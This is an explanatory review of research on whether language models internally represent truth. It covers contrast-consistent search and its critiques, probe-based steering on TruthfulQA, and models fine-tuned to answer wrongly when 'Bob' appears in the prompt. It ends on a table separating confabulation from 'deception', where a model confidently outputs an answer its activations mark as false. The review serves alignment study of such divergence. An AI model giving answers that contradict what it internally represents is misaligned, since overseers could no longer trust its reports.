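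GPT-J is the only one of the six models that is a base model trained to predict the next token. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further on question answering and other tasks. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words. To be able to query these two models, Burns and colleagues then trained them on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

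The table gives accuracy in per cent. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for querying so that the model gives each answer half the time. The last two columns show accuracy when a misleading text comes before each question.

| Model | Querying | CCS | Supervised probe | Querying, misled | CCS, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 56.0 | 73.2 |
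| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 71.2 |

CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for querying. These averages leave out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. In 2022, it was surprising that a method without labels could match the models' own answers at all. However, T5 accounts for almost two thirds of the advantage, and querying T5 worked little better than guessing, perhaps because the question format did not suit it.

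The result for GPT-J is the most relevant to whether text prediction produces a representation of truth. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy, which beat querying by 5.7 points but is not far above chance. Chance is itself slightly above 50% here because the better sign was chosen on each test set. The supervised probe reached 78.1%, so GPT-J's activations contained far more information about the correct answers than CCS recovered.

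Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They placed the answer in the middle of the prompt, so the model's output at the final token should reveal little about it. CCS classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a score computed from the outputs. Training on text alone had therefore produced activations that distinguished correct descriptions of a review from incorrect ones. But because Burns and colleagues chose an uninformative output, the gap does not show that the model would have stated the wrong answer if queried properly.

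A direction found on one dataset often worked on others. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews, its accuracy averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly higher than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. CCS is therefore unlikely to have found only a quirk of each dataset. However, the researchers helped the transfer somewhat by normalising each dataset separately and again choosing the better sign for each test.

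### The misleading-prefix test

In the most direct test of whether activations and outputs disagree, Burns and colleagues prefixed questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon and that the square root of banana is 42. They reasoned that a model imitating this text would answer the next question wrongly even if it represented the right answer internally. UnifiedQA's accuracy when queried fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

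The evidence from this test comes from one model, UnifiedQA. Querying accuracy changed by no more than about three points in the other five. In GPT-J, the model trained purely to predict the next token, it rose from 56.0% to 59.2%, so GPT-J was not misled, and CCS was only two points ahead. UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions correctly, so its result cannot show that what CCS found came from text prediction.

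The prefix may not have misled even UnifiedQA in the intended way. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggest that the model may have been handling unfamiliar input badly. On film reviews, the prefix made words such as "positive" and "negative" less probable and irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers, more probable. It may have made the model worse at producing the right kind of answer, rather than more likely to give a false one.

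The prefix did not affect CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder, but it lowered accuracy on the decoder, which is closer to the output, from 81.0% to 73.5%. The encoder's activations still distinguished right from wrong answers after the outputs had become less reliable. This supports the narrower claim that one part of a model can retain information that another part fails to use.

### Arbitrary features can satisfy the same losses

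Burns and colleagues justified CCS by claiming that few features other than truth would be consistent across contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems against this claim.

By the first theorem, a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an odd number of letters. Suppose a probe gives *p*(Yes) = 1 and *p*(No) = 0 for every question with an odd number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. For an odd question the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0. For an even question they are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and min{0, 1}² = 0. The averaged prediction is 1 for odd questions and 0 for even ones, so it depends only on the number of letters and not on the correct answer. The probe in the earlier example had a total loss of 0.05, so CCS would rate it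 worse than this one even if its answer was correct.

The outputs of a real probe never reach exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem therefore covers any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the sorting, a new probe outputs 1 − *p*(Yes) in place of *p*(Yes) and 1 − *p*(No) in place of *p*(No). The new probe reproduces the sorting on every question and has the same total loss as the original when the corrected confidence loss is used. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both losses stay at 0.01, but the prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15.

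The theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth, but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that CCS will find a probe for letter-counting or anything else, because training may not reach a probe that exists mathematically. CCS uses linear probes, which can detect only what the model already represents linearly, and a model may not represent whether a question has an odd number of letters. With few training questions and activations of several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any sorting of those questions, but such a probe would fail on new ones. The direction CCS finds in practice depends on what the model represents most prominently, and identifying it requires experiments.

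### Random words and an opinionated character

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, a base model; T5-11B, an encoder-decoder model; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 post-trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, applied to the difference between the activations in each pair. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained from ten and kept only the run with the lowest loss.

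In their simplest experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%. Principal component analysis, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead classified the prompts by their final word, some of the probes with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed a separation between positive and negative reviews, but it was less prominent than the one between "Banana" and "Shed". T5-11B gave similar results on two of three datasets, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words.

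It may seem odd that CCS can find these words at all. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same score and have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. They cite evidence that models also represent combinations of features, including whether exactly one of two features is present. Such a combination can differ within a pair even if one of its components does not. For a positive review, write +1 for "Banana" and for the completion "positive", and −1 for "Shed" and for "negative":

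| Final word | Completion | Word alone | Completion × word | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | "positive" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Banana | "negative" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shed | "positive" | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Shed | "negative" | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The product of completion and word has opposite signs within each pair, as truth does. Truth is also a product of this kind, because a text is true when its completion matches the correct answer. CCS can therefore find any property of the question that the model combines with the completion, not only the correct answer.

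A more realistic experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character named Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" regardless of the review. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the reviews. The effect was similarly clear on T5-FLAN-XXL only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the completion, without tracking her beliefs.

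The third experiment removed this shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion on the passage. The task was to choose the passage's topic, and the prompt's examples showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, giving the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other two methods remained accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with and without the change. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

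This experiment is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the completed text reads "Alice says" followed by a choice. Alice habitually names the wrong topic when the text is about a company, so an accurate report of what she says also names the wrong topic. Even a genuine truth direction might therefore favour her answer. This objection applies less to the explicit-opinion experiment, where the completion begins "I think it is".

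Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. Using TruthfulQA, they compared a plain question about whether an answer was true with prompts that first gave an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Some of the prompts with the instruction also attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". Accuracy on Chinchilla was higher with the instruction, especially for principal component analysis and k-means. They argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such details. One possible reply is that the instruction causes the model to actively evaluate the truth of its input, which Burns and colleagues said CCS requires.

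Laurito and colleagues' version of this test helps to decide between these readings. On the base model Mistral-7B and a dataset of claims that includes common misconceptions, the accuracy of principal component analysis rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either instruction. The accuracy of CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the literal instruction and 76% with the professor instruction. A supervised probe reached 81% with all three prompts, so the activations contained as much linearly readable information about the right answer under the plain prompt as under the others. The instructions mainly made that information more prominent, which helped the methods without labels because they depend on its prominence.

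### Contrast pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues had already found that principal component analysis on the differences within contrast pairs reached 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, concluded that most of the method's success comes from the contrast pairs and very little from the consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues' tests support this, because CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

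A short calculation, which Laurito and colleagues set out, explains the agreement. Let *X* be the position of the "Yes" activation along some direction and *Y* that of the "No" activation. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*],

where E denotes the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If *X* = 1 and *Y* = −1 in half of the pairs and the reverse in the rest, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If *X* and *Y* are always equal, it is zero. Principal component analysis maximises this variance, so it already favours directions that are confident and consistent.

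*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the role of each loss on the base model Llama-2-7B. On five datasets where ordinary CCS scored between 87% and 100%, a probe trained with only the confidence loss scored between 81% and 100%, and one trained with only the consistency loss scored between 60% and 70%. The confidence loss is meant to prevent the solution in which every output is 0.5, but blocking that solution by other means did not restore the consistency-only probe's accuracy. The main effect of the confidence loss was to pull the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. Along a direction with hardly any variation, all the outputs are close to 0.5, so *p*(Yes) and *p*(No) add up to nearly 1 even if the direction has nothing to do with truth.

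However, principal component analysis cannot always replace CCS. When Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop after the answer, the top component classified only 51% of the statements about cities correctly, while the second component reached 97% and CCS typically reached 98%. The top component was probably a direction with high overall variance that had little to do with the contrast within pairs.

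Both findings support the idea that base models represent something close to truth. CCS reached at least 98% accuracy on statements about cities and Spanish translations in Llama-2-7B without labels for training. On such data, a direction that separates true from false is among the most prominent differences between the two versions of a statement. A supervised probe's success is little evidence of prominence, because such a probe can find even a faint feature. But these statements, from Marks and Tegmark, are simple and differ in little besides truth, which helps truth stand out.

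### Repairs

If an unsupervised method finds whatever feature is most prominent, one remedy is to remove other prominent features first. Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation averages the two activations in each pair, groups the averages into clusters and then normalises each cluster separately. In the Banana and Shed example, truth and the product of completion and word both cancel out in the average, because they have opposite signs within a pair. The word alone does not cancel, so the pairs tend to be clustered by word. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product is +1 for every text with the completion "positive", so subtracting the average of those texts removes it. Truth remains because it varies from review to review within the cluster.

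On Mistral-7B with random words, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and principal component analysis from 51% to 81%, compared with 94% for a supervised probe. With Alice's explicit opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but principal component analysis hardly changed (68% and 69%). Cluster normalisation made no difference to prompt sensitivity. Laurito and colleagues say it also cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

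The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues find that this seems to hold in practice but say it may need more investigation. It is questionable for film reviews because a positive review is positive whichever completion follows it. If the clusters separated positive from negative reviews, every "positive" completion in the positive cluster would be true, and normalisation would remove truth just as it removes the random word.

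Other repairs change the search itself. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues proposed a different loss function that appears to give higher accuracy than CCS. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search with a calculation that has an exact solution. One version finds the directions with the largest value of −2E[*XY*], the consistency term in the variance formula. The result does not depend on random starting weights, whereas the accuracy of CCS on one dataset of sentence pairs had ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 runs that differed only in those weights.

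The calculation also produces a ranked list of directions, which is relevant to a possible answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Burns had argued in 2022 that truth might be one of only a few features with the right consistency, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that models represent many features, and that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help them predict internet text. Neither Burns nor Farquhar and colleagues had counted such features in a real model.

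Schouten and Bloem's results partly support both. For reviews of Amazon products, one direction stood out clearly and classified 94% of examples correctly. For COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. The more prominent one tracked whether an event was pleasant, distinguishing "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The other predicted the plausible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. For several other datasets, no direction stood out clearly. Listing the candidates can therefore work when there are few, but Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to interpret one direction and use labels to identify the other.

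Results on newer models also suggest that unsupervised probes depend on how prominent the desired feature is. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes at every layer of models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Both supervised and unsupervised probes did worse in the first half of the layers, but only the unsupervised ones improved suddenly. The paper's explanation is that unsupervised probes assume the desired feature is the most salient difference within contrast pairs.

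Another approach adds further consistency requirements. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Completing both statements with "Yes" and "No" gives four texts. Their contradiction index is

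*p*(safe, Yes) × *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) × *p*(harmful, No),

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If it gives 0.92 to the safe statement and 0.14 to the harmful one when each ends in "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 when each ends in "No", the index is about 0.20. With 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", it is about 0.77. Post-trained models gave more stable results than base models.

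These checks can expose an incoherent probe, but a coherent probe need not track truth. For example, a probe for social acceptability could accept every safe statement, reject every harmful one and have an index of zero. Farquhar and colleagues expect any new consistency requirement to have the same problem, because the beliefs of a speaker the model imitates would usually satisfy it too.

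## Does the correct answer survive inside a model that repeats a falsehood?

Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to get right, so the models' answers rarely differed from the truth. A harder test uses falsehoods that a model imitates from its training text or its prompt. If a base model has learned to infer truth, its activations should still distinguish the true answer when it outputs a false one. Researchers have tested this with misconceptions that a model picked up in training, false examples in the prompt, and models they trained to make particular mistakes.

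### Misconceptions learned from text

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied the base model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite misconceptions. They joined every question to each of its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 texts. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each contributing a vector to the activation. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the output of each head at the last token.

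Probes on many of the heads did no better than guessing. The best single-head probe, in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the held-out texts correctly, and a probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%. The benchmark has more false answers than true ones, so a classifier that always chose "false" would score about 56%.

When LLaMA-7B wrote its own answers, only about 32% of them were true. Probe accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher, although Li and colleagues put the gap at 40. Either gap is hard to interpret because the probe only has to choose between two labels for an answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to produce a true answer itself.

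Li and colleagues then used the probes to steer the model. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output **x** of each one, at every new token, to

**x** + *ασ***θ**.

Here **θ** is the head's mass-mean direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and *α* sets the strength. In the comparison of directions, *α* = 20 worked best for LLaMA-7B. This moves each head's output by 20 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

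The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B and two versions of it post-trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them. The third column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The fourth shows how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than the false alternatives. The last column is the average prediction error on ordinary web text.

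| Model | True answers (%) | True × informative (%) | True answer ranked first (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca (post-trained) | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna (post-trained) | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The choice of direction matters. Random directions left LLaMA-7B's share of true answers almost unchanged at 32.3%, while a CCS direction raised it to 34.7% and the probe's weights raised it to 36.3%. The mass-mean direction raised it well above both.

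Steering also has drawbacks. Stronger steering made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" to more questions. Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from 93% to 84% (the third column divided by the second). The increase in loss means that, on (geometric) average, LLaMA-7B gave the actual next token of web text about 22% less probability, and Vicuna about 50% less.

Steering changed the models' written answers far more than their rankings of candidate answers. Alpaca gave true answers twice as often, but it ranked a true answer first only four percentage points more often. If steering had made the model rely more on a representation of truth, the rankings should have improved more. The vector may instead push the model towards cautious or negative answers, which are often correct on TruthfulQA.

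Results on other benchmarks suggest that style explains at most part of the improvement. With directions and settings from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing the right answer rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries (Natural Questions), from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. A preference for debunking should help less on these questions because they do not centre on misconceptions.

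Much of the improvement was also possible without changing any activations. In a separate comparison that used 5% of the questions, adding examples with true answers to the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 49.1%. Using both raised it to 53.5%. The model could therefore express some of this information when the prompt showed it what kind of answer to give.

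Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads a model to represent real-world truths even when its output indicates otherwise. Their experiment on LLaMA-7B is well suited to testing this because the model learned both the misconceptions and any knowledge that contradicts them by predicting text. Their conclusion depends on whether the probes detected truth or the way people write true answers to TruthfulQA.

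### Cues in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers

TruthfulQA's questions usually presuppose something false, so the true answers often deny something. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reveals about which answer is true, using 790 questions that each had one true and one false answer. The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones.

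Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. Without seeing the question, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The AUROC fell to 0.592 when they removed the negation features. Li and colleagues compared their probes with the 50% expected from guessing, but a baseline closer to 69% would be more appropriate. The probes' exact margin over that baseline is unknown because Li and colleagues used a larger set of answers.

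Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who trained the language model Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. The model reached 83% accuracy, almost the same as Li and colleagues' best probe. But as Namjoo and colleagues point out, a language model can recognise many false answers from its knowledge of the world. The 83% therefore reflects both cues and knowledge, and does not show that cues alone can explain the probe's accuracy.

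TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without the question. The tree eliminates answers by comparing them with one another, which a probe given one answer at a time cannot do. Lin, Chua and Evans then released a two-answer version. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they chose false answers similar in format and length to the true ones where possible. Namjoo and colleagues tested this version, so the cues they found remained after the revision.

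To find out whether probes use such cues, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs of answers about the same misconceptions and reversed the cues. The false answers were longer, began with a negation and contained hedges, while the true ones were plain positive assertions. The researchers trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the final-layer activations of six small language models, and tested them on the new pairs. Five of the models have base-model names, and the sixth, Phi-3.5-mini, is post-trained.

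Four of the six classifiers scored below 50%. The one for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, although it scored 63.4% on naturally written answers to other factual questions. A classifier that detected truth would have done about equally well on both. Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on a subset of TruthfulQA from which they had removed the most revealing pairs. This raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs from 26.7% to 45.0% and the SmolLM2-1.7B classifier's from 42.7% to 63.4%.

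These results do not transfer directly to Li and colleagues' probes, because Namjoo and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in the last layer, where information about truth is often harder to read than in the middle layers. But their results still show that a probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn the wording of the answers instead of their truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) supports this concern. It reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat two output-based methods by nearly 20 points on that benchmark but scored close to chance on some of eight other datasets.

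The 83.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA-7B represents common misconceptions as false. A stronger test would train the probe on unrelated facts and apply it to misconceptions whose true and false versions are written in the same style.

### How often recent models repeat misconceptions

LLaMA-7B and the GPT-3 models that Lin and colleagues tested repeated misconceptions much more often than recent assistants do. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a post-trained model from 2024, is probably close to human performance on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA.

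Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four post-trained models whether 50 popular claims about psychology were true. The claims included "We only use 10% of our brains" and "People are either left-brained or right-brained". Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the claims, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The comparable rates for people were 63% and 51%. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the newest ones.

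With 50 claims, an acceptance rate of 8% means four acceptances, some of which may not be errors. The list of myths includes the claims that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups, and a careful reader might defend these claims.

The rates also depended on the prompt. Models generally accepted more myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the claim. In another test, Koopman and Zuccon first asked each model to explain why the claim was a myth, then gave it that explanation along with the question. Three of the models then accepted no myths, and GPT-4o accepted 8%. The models could therefore produce refutations of myths they had accepted, although the first request had already told them that the claim was a myth. When Koopman and Zuccon instead asked for a passage supporting the claim and supplied that, acceptance rose to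 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but fell to 4% for Llama 4.

The study cannot show why the rates were low. Koopman and Zuccon note that the training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements of these myths. All four models also had post-training, which may have taught them to reject myths. The low rates are compatible with a 2021 suggestion by Lin and colleagues that training objectives other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than scale alone.

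### False examples in the prompt

A prompt can also make a model give a false answer it would not otherwise give. The misleading prefix that Burns and colleagues used had little effect on base models. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, misled them more effectively by giving them up to 40 examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, all vegetables might have the label "sport", so the prompt would contain "tomato: sport" and "garlic: sport", followed by "beet" for the model to label.

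Halawi and colleagues tested eight base models, including GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and post-trained versions of three of them. They used 14 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and identifying topics. Given 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when their labels were wrong than when they were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern, not just making random errors.

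To see when the copying began, they applied the model's own final step to the activations of earlier layers. A language model normally multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for each possible next token. If **h***ₗ* is the activation after layer *l*, the scores at that layer are

*W* · LayerNorm(**h***ₗ*),

where LayerNorm rescales the activation as the model does before its usual output. This technique, known as the logit lens, requires no training. It is also a stricter test than probing. A probe can find the right answer in any direction, while the logit lens finds it only if the activation already favours the right word in the form that the model uses for output.

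In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. Over the next few layers, which Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, the two diverged, and accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 (of 28) on all but two datasets. It came around layer 9 (of 32) in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 (of 32) in Llama-2-7B.

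Removing the layers after the split should therefore reduce the copying. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for three base models, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
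| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points of accuracy lost to wrong examples. The improvement was small in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. Even in GPT-J, accuracy after layer 16 was 16 points lower with wrong examples than with correct ones, so the wrong examples had already lowered accuracy considerably by then. The Llama-2-7B results support the finding better, since the model's answers after layer 19 were more accurate than its final answers on all 14 datasets. The three post-trained models followed the same pattern as the base models.

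Halawi and colleagues traced much of the copying to attention heads. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy with wrong examples in the prompt to 47.6%, nearly as much as removing the late layers. Switching off only the small neural networks in those layers left accuracy at 38.0%.

They then searched for "false induction heads", which copy labels from similar earlier examples. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of earlier examples in the same class, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. Suppose there are three classes and the model has to label "beet". A head with 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores 0. High-scoring heads appeared mainly around and after the critical layers.

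Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between its accuracy with correct examples and with wrong ones by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy with correct examples hardly changed. Switching off five random heads had little effect. Halawi and colleagues had selected the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads contribute to copying on quite different tasks.

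One objection is that the model has simply learned new meanings for the labels. If "negative" now means "positive", answering "negative" for a favourable review is not an error. The researchers tested this by replacing the labels for film reviews with "A" and "B". If the original words had become arbitrary symbols, the early layers should have behaved the same in both cases. But intermediate accuracy exceeded chance only with the original words, so their ordinary meaning still influenced the early layers.

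These results fit the idea that a base model first works out an answer and later overrides it with one copied from the prompt. The model learned to classify the texts through text prediction, and the experimenters supplied the wrong answers in the prompt. However, most of these tasks concern the content of a given text, so they reveal little about remembered facts. Some of the improvement from removing layers is also unrelated to falsehood, since stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct examples. And once the output favors the wrong answer, the logit lens cannot show whether the model has erased the right one or kept it in a direction that no longer determines the output.

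### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes could still find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They used eight base models: six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each one separately on 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. Under Bob's rules, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere only if it is in the eastern hemisphere.

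"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model answers correctly, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where it answers incorrectly. The test shows whether a probe learned to detect the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, which are the same in the training prompts.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

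(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers with Alice. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob on his wrong labels and scored against the correct answers. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder questions had, for example, larger numbers in a sum or a less populous city. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It therefore recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 between floor and ceiling, or about three quarters, and the paper reports 75%.

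The results varied widely between datasets. The same method recovered 92% of the gap for both sentiment and hemispheres, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For capitals and book authorship, the models had hardly learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover. The two unsupervised methods, CCS and principal component analysis on contrast pairs, averaged 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the data, as their designers intended, they averaged 15% and 36% respectively.

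Probes from the middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer with Bob, while probes from later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which the probe did nearly as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. Its AUROC had to exceed 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin over 0.5. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, the first layer to reach 0.88 would qualify.

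The later layers still contained the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on correct labels for prompts containing Bob, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on prompts containing Alice. Late-layer probes trained on Alice prompts had failed on Bob prompts because they had learned a direction that tracked the model's output, even though another direction still separated right answers from wrong ones.

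The wrong answer also persisted. Probes trained on prompts with Bob to predict his labels did not switch to the model's output when tested on prompts with Alice, even on questions where the two characters disagree. The activations therefore seem to contain both answers whichever one the model gives, and the experimenters' labels determine which one the probe detects. This weakens the case for treating the correct answer as the model's own opinion, especially for prompts about what Bob thinks, where the wrong answer is an accurate report of his view.

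Unlike the misconceptions in LLaMA-7B, this divergence came entirely from the experimenters' further training. That training included Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's wrong ones, so it may have created or strengthened the direction that the probes found. The base models could already judge sentiment or recall where cities are to some extent, and the recovered share increased with the capability of the base model. But the experiment did not isolate the part of the representation that came from text prediction.

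Mallen and colleagues made most of the quirky models with further training that changes the weights only slightly. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. A model that learns an error through much more extensive training might retain less of the correct answer.

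## How large is the gap between probes and outputs, and what kind of gap is it?

Misconceptions, false examples and deliberate further training all push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Probes are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers even on ordinary factual questions, where there is no such push. Estimates of the gap range from zero to more than 20 percentage points, and much of the variation comes from how researchers read the model's output.

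### Disagreements with different degrees of confidence

A comparison of average accuracy cannot show whether a model is confident of answers that its activations mark as false. Liu and colleagues therefore compared queries and probes question by question. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement, which this table illustrates with invented probabilities:

| Kind of disagreement | Query's probability for the right answer | Probe's probability for the right answer |
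|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "Deception" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Heterogeneity, on some questions | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Heterogeneity, on other questions | 0.95 | 0.45 |

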